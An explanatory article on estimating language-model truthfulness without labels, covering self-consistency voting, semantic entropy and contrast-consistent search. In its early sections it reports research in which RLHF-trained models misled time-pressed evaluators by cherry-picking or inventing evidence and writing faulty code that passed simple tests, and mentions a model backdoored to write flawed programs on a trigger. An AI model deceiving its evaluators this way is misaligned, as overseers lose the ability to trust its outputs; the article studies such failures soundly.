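# Self-consistency, semantic entropy and contrast-consistency as signals of truth without labels

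## Judging truth without knowing the answer

Self-consistency, semantic entropy and contrast-consistency are three methods for estimating whether a large language model's answer is true when the person asking has no correct answer to check it against. A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, based on patterns it has learned from a large body of writing about which pieces tend to follow which. Researchers normally grade a model's answers against gold labels, which are reference answers already accepted as correct. These three methods instead compute a label-free signal, a score that depends only on the model's outputs or internal state. Each method treats some form of agreement within the model as evidence of truth.

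### Why labels run out

Such a score is needed because of how developers train language models. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict human writing, which repeats mistakes. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and tested language models on them. Asked what happens to people who crack their knuckles a lot, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that they may develop arthritis. The best model answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. For example, the largest GPT-3 said that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but uninformative answer.

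Those scores describe models that are now long out of date, but the explanation for them is less dated. Lin and colleagues separate two causes of error. One is a failure to learn, which more training should fix. For example, GPT-3 gave 14,812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643. The other is that the training text itself makes a false answer likely. They call such an answer an "imitative falsehood", and a model that fits the text better should produce it more often.

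Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that even a model fitted to error-free text will make errors, particularly on arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they predict that the model will get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. When they asked an open model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

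A later stage of training usually brings in human judgement. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, developers train a second model to imitate the ratings, and they then train the language model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of this training when evaluators have little time. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Training raised the evaluators' approval by 6 to 9 percentage points, depending on the reward, but barely changed how often the model was correct. With a reward built for the task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% after it. On programming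 problems, where the reward was an automatic stand-in for human checking, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 18 percentage points. The trained models cherry-picked or invented supporting evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to run.

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) describe how a model trained to imitate people copies their errors, while one trained for human approval is rewarded for errors that people miss. They argue that both problems come from what training optimises, so a bigger model probably won't fix them. The difficulty grows as models take on work that people cannot check at all. For that situation, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) describe two approaches in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised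 Elicitation*. One is to train on easy questions with reliable labels and hope that the accuracy carries over to hard ones. The other is to train without labels.

### Truth and the things that resemble it

Suppose a visitor asks a neighbour when the pharmacy closes on Sundays, and the neighbour says six. The answer is true if the pharmacy closes at six, and plausible if six is a typical closing time for a pharmacy. Confidence is how sure the neighbour is. Consistency is whether the neighbour says six again next week, and also says "no" when asked whether the pharmacy is open at seven. If the pharmacy changed its closing time to five last month, the answer is false, even though it can still be plausible, confident and consistent.

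Plausibility is the easiest of these properties for a fluent model to produce. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* shows that models can learn to produce it through training, and *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that model-written rationales can shift people's ratings of an answer's plausibility even when the model wasn't trained against the raters. Label-free methods therefore measure the model's own confidence and consistency rather than how its answers read.

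The neighbour in the example is honest but, on this occasion, not truthful. *Truthful AI* (2021) makes the distinction exact with three definitions, each of which must hold for every statement $S$:

- Truthful: if the system states $S$, then $S$ is true.
- Honest: if the system states $S$, then the system believes $S$.
- Undeluded: if the system believes $S$, then $S$ is true.

Honesty and freedom from delusion together imply truthfulness, because the second and third conditions chain into the first. Honesty alone guarantees nothing about the world. (A system that has no beliefs and makes no statements satisfies all three definitions trivially, and silence alone is enough for the first two. Lin and colleagues counted "No comment" as truthful for the same reason, and so they scored informativeness separately; only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.)

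*Truthful AI* leaves partly open what "belief" means for a language model. It asks only that the beliefs we ascribe should predict the system's behaviour where it acts competently, and should correspond naturally to the computations that cause that behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, compares a model's statement with its belief after checking that the model holds the belief consistently. Consistency there is evidence that the model has a belief, which is a weaker claim than that the belief is correct. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides failures of truthfulness into dishonesty and lack of capability. A method that recovered a model's beliefs perfectly would expose dishonesty but not honest mistakes.

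### How a model produces an answer, and how sure it is

A model reads a question as a string of tokens, pieces of text often three or four characters long. It assigns a probability to every token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the string and repeats. Sampling means picking at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can yield different answers on different runs. A setting called temperature, $T$, controls how random the picks are by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to sum to one. If two candidate tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1, they have probabilities of about 0.84 and 0.16 at temperature 0.5. Near temperature zero, the model almost always picks the more likely token.

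Asking a model the same question many times gives an estimate of its answer distribution, which is the probability that it gives each possible answer. The modal answer is the one it gives most often. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) uses next-word prediction to show how the shape of a distribution can vary. A model that has seen the name "Lionel Messi" often in training gives "footballer" a high probability after "Lionel Messi is a", but its distribution after "John Smith is a" is flat, with no word much more likely than the others.

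Entropy measures the flatness. If the model gives answer $a$ with probability $p(a)$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a).$$

A model that always gives the same answer has entropy 0. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and answers Paris seven times, Rome twice and Berlin once. The estimated entropy is about 0.80. Ten different answers would give 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the entropy would also be 0 if the model answered Rome all ten times.

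Whether a concentrated distribution deserves trust depends on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. Take the probability of the modal answer as the model's confidence. The model is calibrated if, among all the questions on which its confidence is 70%, it is right on 70%. To put a number on the mismatch, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

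$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of predictions, and ECE stands for expected calibration error.

Models fresh from pretraining ("base models") do surprisingly well on this measure. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found that base models are well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they reply in a word or a sentence. They argue that if a model put 70% on answers that were right only 60% of the time, it could predict the training text better by moving some probability elsewhere, and pretraining tends to correct errors that are this easy to fix. The argument is part proof and part conjecture, and it requires that the model can predict the spread of its own answers before it starts writing.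 Consistent with this, calibration broke down when the models reasoned step by step before answering. It also broke down after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open models on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning and the chat format, both standard in the assistants most people use, made the models' confidence less reliable. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but also raised calibration error by 13.1, and the usual chat format added another 2.7 points of error. The worst case was a small Gemma 3 model, whose calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.42. The researchers also showed the models candidate answers, sometimes as the model's own reply and sometimes as the user's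 suggestion, and found that the models gave the same answer markedly higher confidence when it appeared as their own.

Calibration is an average over a set of questions, so a model could be well calibrated on general trivia and badly overconfident on a set like TruthfulQA, whose questions Lin and colleagues chose because people get them wrong. And if a model is right on 95% of the questions where its confidence is 95%, that confidence can't be used to identify the 5% it got wrong.

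### Activations, probes and the grading of detectors

Outputs are not the only thing one can observe. Between reading a text and choosing a token, a model computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, called hidden activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads them. In its commonest form it multiplies each number in the activation vector $\phi(x)$ for a text $x$ by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

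$$p(x) = \sigma\bigl(\theta^{\top}\phi(x) + b\bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ contains the weights, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. Researchers usually fit $\theta$ and $b$ on statements they have already marked true or false. The model itself stays unchanged.

Researchers often grade probes and other error detectors by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, three wrong answers and two right ones make six wrong-right pairs, and a detector that orders five of them correctly has an AUROC of 0.83. A detector's AUROC also depends on which errors it is tested on. One probing method reached 0.993 on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs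 when a trigger appeared. When Wen and colleagues tried the method on errors that ordinary RLHF had made persuasive, it did no better than chance.

Computing an AUROC requires gold labels, so researchers have to validate a label-free signal on questions whose answers they know and then trust it on questions whose answers they don't. Canavan and colleagues argue that the usual test sets are too favorable to the techniques being tested. These sets tend to have equal numbers of true and false examples and a definite answer to every question, and they rarely contain a feature that is more salient to the model than truth. On datasets they built without these advantages, none of the techniques they tried, whether label-free or trained on easy questions, performed reliably.

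### The inference that the tests share

Self-consistency and semantic entropy use a model's outputs, while contrast-consistent search (CCS) uses its activations. Self-consistency (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022, *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*) samples many worked answers to one question and keeps the most frequent final answer. Semantic entropy (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*) is computed by grouping answers that mean the same thing and measuring the entropy over those groups. CCS, which Burns and colleagues introduced, trains a probe without labels on contrast pairs, in which the same question is completed once with "yes" and once with "no". Training pushes the probe's two scores away from 0.5 and towards a sum of one.

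Underneath the differences, the reasoning is the same each time:

1. True beliefs agree with one another.
2. This answer agrees with the model's other answers, or with its internal representations.
3. So this answer is probably true.

Each group has its own version of the first premise. Wang and colleagues hypothesise that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, "tend to have greater agreement in their final answer" than incorrect ones. Manakul and colleagues expect that facts a model has learned will recur across samples, while invented claims will diverge. Burns and colleagues rely on the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they expect few other features inside a model to obey it.

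Philosophers have long argued over whether agreement is evidence of truth. Coherentism is the view that a belief is justified by fitting with other beliefs. Olsson (2025), in *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, traces one version to the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who compared agreeing beliefs to witnesses in court whose matching testimony can settle a case that none of them could settle alone. Two standard objections to coherentism apply almost directly to language models. The isolation objection is that it is unclear how agreement within a system could be evidence about anything outside it. The alternative systems objection is that many incompatible systems can each be perfectly coherent, but at most one of them is right.

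The witness comparison also shows what agreement needs in order to count. Let two witnesses each pick a culprit from $n$ suspects. Each is right with probability $r$, independently of the other, and spreads any errors evenly over the innocent. If they name the same person, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{r^2}{r^2 + (1-r)^2/(n-1)}.$$

With ten suspects and $r = 0.5$, agreement raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.9. With $r = 0.1$, which is blind guessing, it stays at 0.1. This illustrates a result that *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* takes from formal epistemology, that agreement raises the probability of truth only if each witness has some credibility alone. Independence matters as much. If the second witness just repeats the first, they always agree, and the probability stays at 0.5 however many more witnesses do the same.

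Repeated samples from a language model are drawn separately, but they all come from one model with one training history, so whatever misled it on the first answer is still there for the fortieth. Farquhar and colleagues therefore restrict their claim to confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary and so change when the question is asked again. They exclude errors that a model repeats because its training text contained them. True answers may well agree with one another, but agreement is evidence that an answer is true only if false answers agree less often, which has to be established separately.

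## Agreement among repeated answers

### Choosing an answer by vote

Self-consistency decoding replaces a model's single answer with the winner of a vote among many. (Decoding is the general name for turning a model's token probabilities into text.) Wang and colleagues did it in four steps:

1. Put a few worked examples before the question, so that the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers.
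2. Sample many responses at a temperature above zero, so that the reasoning varies. The main experiments used 40.
3. Extract the final answer from each response. In arithmetic, this was the first number after the words "The answer is".
4. Return the most frequent answer.

If the $m$ samples end in the answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$, the output is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a],$$

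where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning affects the vote only through the answer it reaches. One test problem describes a 60-mile bike trip with a stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks for the distance between the stops. One sampled chain subtracted both 20 and 15 from 60. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20. Both count as votes for 25.

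The usual method at the time was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step. On the bike problem it gave 40, leaving out the second stop. Greedy decoding can miss the modal answer because it follows only one path. Suppose a model can open its reasoning in three ways. The first has probability 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, while the other two have probability 0.3 each and lead to the right one. Greedy decoding takes the first opening and is wrong every time, even though the right answer has 60% of the probability.

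The gains were large for 2022. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, the vote raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.1% to 78.0%. Gains were smaller on questions that depend more on general knowledge. PaLM's accuracy rose from 75.3% to 81.6% on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several facts to answer, and only from 79.0% to 80.7% on the multiple-choice set CommonsenseQA. Five or ten samples were usually enough for most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the response's length-adjusted probability made almost no difference (74.1% for PaLM on GSM8K), because the adjusted probabilities were close to one another. Without the length adjustment, the weighted vote scored only 59.9%.

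Those models are long obsolete, and newer ones solve many of the same problems on the first attempt, so voting has few errors left to correct. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the newer models' accuracy levelled off after a few samples and, in some set-ups, fell at high sample counts.

### Detecting errors

Wang and colleagues also noticed that the winning answer was right more often when it had a larger share of the vote, so agreement is useful for more than choosing an answer. Manakul and colleagues used it to find errors in longer texts, and Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) later used it as a training reward in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

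The SelfCheckGPT method begins with a passage that a model has written at temperature zero, then has the model write 20 more from the same prompt at temperature 1. In the most accurate of the five versions, a language model compares each sentence of the first passage with each of the 20 samples and answers whether the sample supports the sentence. A "yes" scores 0, a "no" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5. The average is the sentence's inconsistency score, so a sentence that 17 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.85. The other versions replace this language model with something that needs less compute, such as a small classifier trained to spot contradictions, or a count of how often the sentence's rarest word appears in the samples.

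For the test, GPT-3 wrote 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Manakul and colleagues graded SelfCheckGPT by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged sentences that are wrong, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. Random flagging scores 73.0 out of 100, GPT-3's own token probabilities scored at most 87.5, and SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4.

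A high score was fairly easy to get because so many of the sentences were wrong. On the harder task of picking out completely invented sentences in passages that weren't invented throughout, SelfCheckGPT scored 53.2, against 29.7 for random flagging. Comparing the sentences with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article instead of the samples raised the score on the harder task to 65.3 but barely changed the score on the easier one. Some of that improvement presumably comes from catching inventions that the samples shared.

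A more recent version uses disagreement as a cue to abstain. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hesitate*, gave 130 prompts to four OpenAI and Anthropic models, sampled five answers to each, and measured instability as the entropy of the five. In 421 of the 520 cases all five answers matched, and 9.5% of those were wrong. In the other 99 cases the majority answer was wrong 61.6% of the time. Answering only when all five matched would have covered 81% of cases with 90.5% accuracy, compared with about 81% for answering everything.

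These pooled figures make the signal look better than it is. Thirty of the prompts asked for things like a sentence without digits, and for these the entropy was computed from a program's verdicts on whether each response had obeyed the instruction. The signal therefore already contained the correctness check, and its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.66 on multiple-choice questions and 0.68 on maths problems. Two-fifths of all the errors (40) were self-consistent, meaning the model repeated the same wrong answer in every sample, so no threshold on instability can detect them.

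### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting a majority comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who published it in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem makes two assumptions:

- Competence: every voter is right with the same probability $p$, and $p$ is greater than one half.
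- Independence: whether some voters are right has no bearing on the probability that others are.

If both hold, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters (taking odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1. For eleven voters, a correct majority needs at least six correct votes, so with $p = 0.6$ its probability is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{\,11-k} \approx 0.75.$$

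With 51 such voters the probability is 0.93, and with 101 it is 0.98. The theorem also implies that adding voters makes a correct majority less likely when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, 11 voters produce a correct majority about 25% of the time, and 51 voters do so about 7% of the time.

Most questions put to a language model have more than two possible answers. *Epistemic Democracy* (List and Goodin, 2001) extends the Condorcet jury theorem to such questions. If each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any other single option, the probability that the correct option gets the most votes approaches 1 as voters are added, even if each voter is right less than half the time.

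### What more samples converge on

The same mathematics applies when the votes are samples from one model. As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the model's probability of producing it, so the vote converges on the most probable answer, whether or not that answer is true.

The table shows the probability that the right answer wins the vote outright in two cases. In the first, a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and two wrong answers 35% and 25% of the time. In the second, it gives the right answer 30% of the time and two wrong answers 50% and 20% of the time. The figures for the first case are List and Goodin's, and those for the second come from the same kind of calculation.

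| Samples | Right answer at 40%, rivals at 35% and 25% | Right answer at 30%, rivals at 50% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 51 | 0.605 | about 0.04 |
| 101 | 0.69 | about 0.01 |
| 1,001 | 0.965 | effectively 0 |

Eleven samples barely help in the first case, because sampling noise can easily hide a lead of five percentage points. In the second case, more samples make things worse. Someone who sees only the votes would also be more confident in the wrong answer that wins the second case with about 50% of the votes than in the right answer that wins the first with about 40%.

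How fast the vote settles depends on the modal answer's lead. Call the lead over the nearest rival $\gamma$, the number of samples $K$ and the number of possible answers $A$. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that the vote returns the modal answer with probability at least

$$1 - (A-1)\,e^{-K\gamma^2/2}.$$

The exponential limits the chance that any one rival catches up, and the factor in front adds up the rivals. Because the lead enters as a square, a lead four times as large needs only a sixteenth as many samples for the same guarantee. With three possible answers, a 95% guarantee takes about 2,950 samples for a lead of 0.05 and 185 for a lead of 0.2. (The bound is cautious. In the first case of the table, 1,001 samples already do better than 95%.)

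Over a whole benchmark, then, accuracy under voting approaches the share of questions whose most probable answer is correct, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives. More samples can't raise this limit. If something outside the model can check answers, a correct answer only needs some chance of being sampled, whereas voting requires it to be the most probable one, as *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) points out. In the second case of the table, eleven samples include the right answer at least once 98% of the time, but it wins the vote only 15% of the time.

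### Independent votes and shared errors

For a fixed model and a fixed question, the samples are independent because each is a separate random draw from the same distribution. Voting can still fail because the model may not be competent on that particular question, even if its average accuracy is high.

Suppose a model averages 60% accuracy on a set of two-answer questions. If it has a 60% chance of being right on every question, a majority vote over eleven samples raises its accuracy to 75%, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. If it instead has a 90% chance on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, the vote is almost always right on the first half but right only 8% of the time on the second, so accuracy falls to 54%. With more samples, it approaches 50%.

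Jury theorists know this as a tension between the two assumptions. Jurors who see the same misleading evidence tend to be wrong together, so their votes are correlated across cases. One can restore independence by considering only cases with that same evidence, but in those cases the jurors are no longer competent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that even a very large group "cannot beat the facts" its members share. For samples from one model, the shared evidence is the model's training. (A panel of different models is no sure escape, since, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) notes, their errors often fall on the same cases.)

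Voting can reduce accuracy on some questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on a set of hard science problems and found that, on most of them, a vote over 64 samples was less accurate than a single answer. Agreement among the first few samples did not predict which problems would benefit from voting. Raising the temperature also does little to help. In *Consensus is Not Verification* (2026), Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues sampled five open models at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, and the most common answer differed between the two in only 2.9% of cases.

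### Why arithmetic suits voting

The right answer can win with far less than half the votes if the wrong answers are scattered. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) gives the extreme case, in which an answer with 20% of the samples wins because the other 80% are all different. Arithmetic often comes closer to this than other subjects do. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will get all five steps of a problem right only 33% of the time, but a mistake in the second step usually produces a different number from a mistake in the fourth. If the mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets less than 7% of the votes, and the right answer wins with 33%.

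Errors cannot scatter on a yes/no question because there is only one wrong answer, so the right answer needs more than half the votes. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 25 samples per question on factual, commonsense, expert-level and forecasting questions, all with two possible answers, and found no consistent gain from voting. The researchers call this the most favourable setting for voting, but it gives voting the least help from scattered errors. They also credit the success of voting in mathematics to external checkers that filter out wrong answers. Wang and colleagues used no checker, so scattered errors explain their gains better.

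Wrong answers scatter only when the errors are random slips. If a model tends to misread a problem in one particular way, many of its chains arrive at the same wrong number. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues looked at maths problems where the most common answer was wrong. That answer made up 65–87% of the wrong responses on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20–63% on the harder AIME exam, depending on the model. Some of this concentration comes from how the problems were selected, since a wrong answer can't be the most common one unless many samples share it. Still, wrong answers on MATH were much more concentrated than in the example, where they scattered ten ways.

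The wrong answers of newer models may be less varied. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared models with reasoning mode on and off and everything else unchanged. In all ten comparisons, covering 74,944 samples from five benchmarks, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match when reasoning was on. On questions with open-ended answers, reasoning cut the number of distinct answers to between 43% and 65% of the number without it. Weighting votes by the model's confidence did not reliably beat a plain count in any of 280 combinations of method, dataset and model.

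Counting votes also requires a rule for when two answers are the same. The rule is simple for numbers and multiple-choice letters, and Wang and colleagues limited their method to questions whose answers come from a fixed set. Arana and colleagues treat 26 and 26.00 as one answer, but their method would count two sentences with the same meaning but different wording as a disagreement.

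## Semantic entropy: measuring disagreement in meaning

Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as disagreement, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups. It gives each question a score rather than choosing an answer. A high score means the model's answer to that question may be arbitrary.

### Wording and meaning

The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Farquhar and colleagues call the entropy computed directly from these sentence probabilities "naive entropy". It mixes uncertainty about what to answer with uncertainty about how to phrase it.

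Suppose one model always answers that the capital of France is Paris, but is equally likely to write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". The entropy over its wordings is $\ln 3$, or about 1.10. A second model is equally likely to write "Paris" or "Rome", so its entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The first model therefore appears more uncertain, even though its answers all mean the same thing. Measured over meanings, the first model's entropy is 0 and the second's is still 0.69.

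Length causes a further distortion, because every extra token makes a sentence less probable. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a sentence probability of 0.11, and twenty give 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the token log-probabilities instead of adding them, which gives 0.8 in both cases. They concede that the correction has little theoretical justification, although it has had some success in practice.

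### Computing the score

The method has four steps:

1. Sample $M$ answers to the question $x$. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups. Compare each new answer with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other, the answer joins that group. If it fits nowhere, it starts a group of its own.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
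4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "She was born in Lyon" entails "She was born in France", but not the other way round, so the two belong in separate groups. The comparison has to take the question into account, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but means the same as "The capital of France is Paris" when it answers "What is the capital of France?" A second language model makes these judgements. Farquhar and colleagues mostly used GPT-3.5, asking it to label each pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. They also tried DeBERTa, a much smaller model trained for this kind of task.

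If $c$ is a set of sentences that share a meaning, the definition is

$$P(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}P(s\mid x),\qquad \mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}P(c\mid x)\,\ln P(c\mid x).$$

These sums run over every sentence the model could possibly write, which nobody can list. The standard version of the method therefore uses only the groups $C_1,\dots,C_k$ that appear in the sample, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one:

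$$\hat P(C_i\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{s\in C_i}\tilde P(s\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{s\in C_j}\tilde P(s\mid x)},\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{SE}}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\hat P(C_i\mid x)\,\ln \hat P(C_i\mid x).$$

Here $\tilde P$ is the length-adjusted probability of a sampled answer. The discrete version ignores the probabilities and counts answers. If $n_i$ of the $M$ answers fall into group $C_i$, then

$$\hat P(C_i\mid x)=\frac{n_i}{M}.$$

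Farquhar and colleagues needed the discrete version for GPT-4, whose token probabilities were unavailable at the time. On the models where they could compute both, the two versions performed about equally well.

Take a model that answers "What is the capital of Australia?" ten times. Six answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90.$$

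If the ten sentences all had different wordings, the entropy over wordings would be at its maximum of 2.30 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If all ten answers mean Canberra, they form one group with probability 1, and the semantic entropy is 0. It is also 0 if all ten mean Sydney.

### The *Nature* experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of five question sets and six open models. The questions covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and simple maths problems. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Each model had to answer in one sentence and from memory. Some of the question sets come with passages that contain the answers, but the researchers withheld these because the models made too few mistakes with them.

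For each question they also took one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and had GPT-4 compare it with the gold label. They then measured how well the entropy of the ten samples predicted errors in the best attempts.

| Method | Use of gold labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | None | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Solved examples in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | None | 0.691 |
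| Supervised probe | Training data | 0.687 |

In P(True), the model judges its own answer. It samples several answers, then receives the full list, along with its most probable answer and the question of whether that answer is true. The score is the probability it assigns to "True". Farquhar and colleagues included up to 20 solved examples in the prompt, so the method used some gold labels. The supervised probe predicted from the model's final activations whether the answer was correct.

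Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes. P(True) seemed to improve as models grew, and the researchers suggest it might become more competitive for very capable models. The probe did worse when the test questions came from a different dataset than its training questions. This mismatch can't affect semantic entropy because it has no training data.

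The comparison with naive entropy is the most informative, because both methods start from the same samples and differ mainly in the grouping. Grouping by meaning accounts for most of the ten-point gain. The comparison with the probe is harder to interpret. A supervised probe can in principle detect any kind of error, so Farquhar and colleagues take its lower score as a sign that arbitrary errors were a main kind of mistake the models made. But they trained the probe on only 400 questions from each dataset, so it may have been weak. Withholding the passages also made arbitrary errors more common than they would be in an assistant that can look things up.

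### Longer texts

A biography makes dozens of claims, and two biographies of the same person can agree on some and differ on others. Grouping whole passages by meaning would therefore put almost every passage in its own group. Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem either, because a model might write about the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. That difference shows uncertainty about the order of the facts, not about the facts themselves.

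Farquhar and colleagues instead turned each claim back into questions:

1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times.
4. The method computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions.

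For this task, they relaxed the grouping rule and counted two answers as equivalent if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. They set the entropy to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who had a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which the researchers marked 45 as wrong. Semantic entropy separated right claims from wrong ones better than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Its advantage was greatest for the most suspect claims. Once the researchers discarded the worst-scoring fifth of claims, P(True) was slightly more accurate on the rest.

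The procedure takes a lot of computation. Asking six questions about each of 150 claims, and sampling three answers to each question, requires 2,700 extra answers for 21 short biographies. Most of the procedure's errors came from the second step, because the generated questions sometimes didn't test the claim well. The test covered only 150 claims from one model, so it illustrates the method more than it measures how well the method works.

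### What counts as a confabulation

In their *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that depend on irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. The paper's title uses the broader term "hallucinations", which researchers apply to almost any false output. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D, in response to identical instructions.

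Besides errors learned from the training text, the researchers exclude two other kinds that can look the same to a user. The model may "lie" because training rewarded it for doing so, or its reasoning may fail systematically. In all three cases the model can give the same wrong answer consistently, and the researchers state that their method "does not guarantee factuality". Their AUROC figures still count every kind of error, because GPT-4 marked only whether an answer was right. The method would presumably score higher than 0.790 on confabulations alone.

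Later work often dropped the restriction. *HalluScan*, a 2026 benchmark of hallucination detectors, describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes predictions of semantic entropy as good proxies for truthfulness, even though two of its authors also worked on the *Nature* paper. Other papers kept the distinction. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026), which tests ways of deciding when to pass a query to another model, adds a measure of token confidence partly because a consistently wrong model has a semantic entropy of zero. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on the common misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

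The looseness extends well beyond semantic entropy. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited 91 major-conference papers with "hallucination" in the title. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as a different task from estimating uncertainty. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Of these, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

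Kim and colleagues also give "confabulation" a different meaning, although Gal is an author of the *Nature* paper too. For them, it is a confident error that persists under every rephrasing of the question, every instruction and every sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a semantic illusion. The sotorasib case is a confabulation under the *Nature* definition and a semantic illusion under the newer one, because the model sometimes got it right. A misconception that the model always repeats is the reverse. The two definitions do overlap where a model gives a different wrong answer every time. (The *Nature* definition applies throughout the discussion here.)

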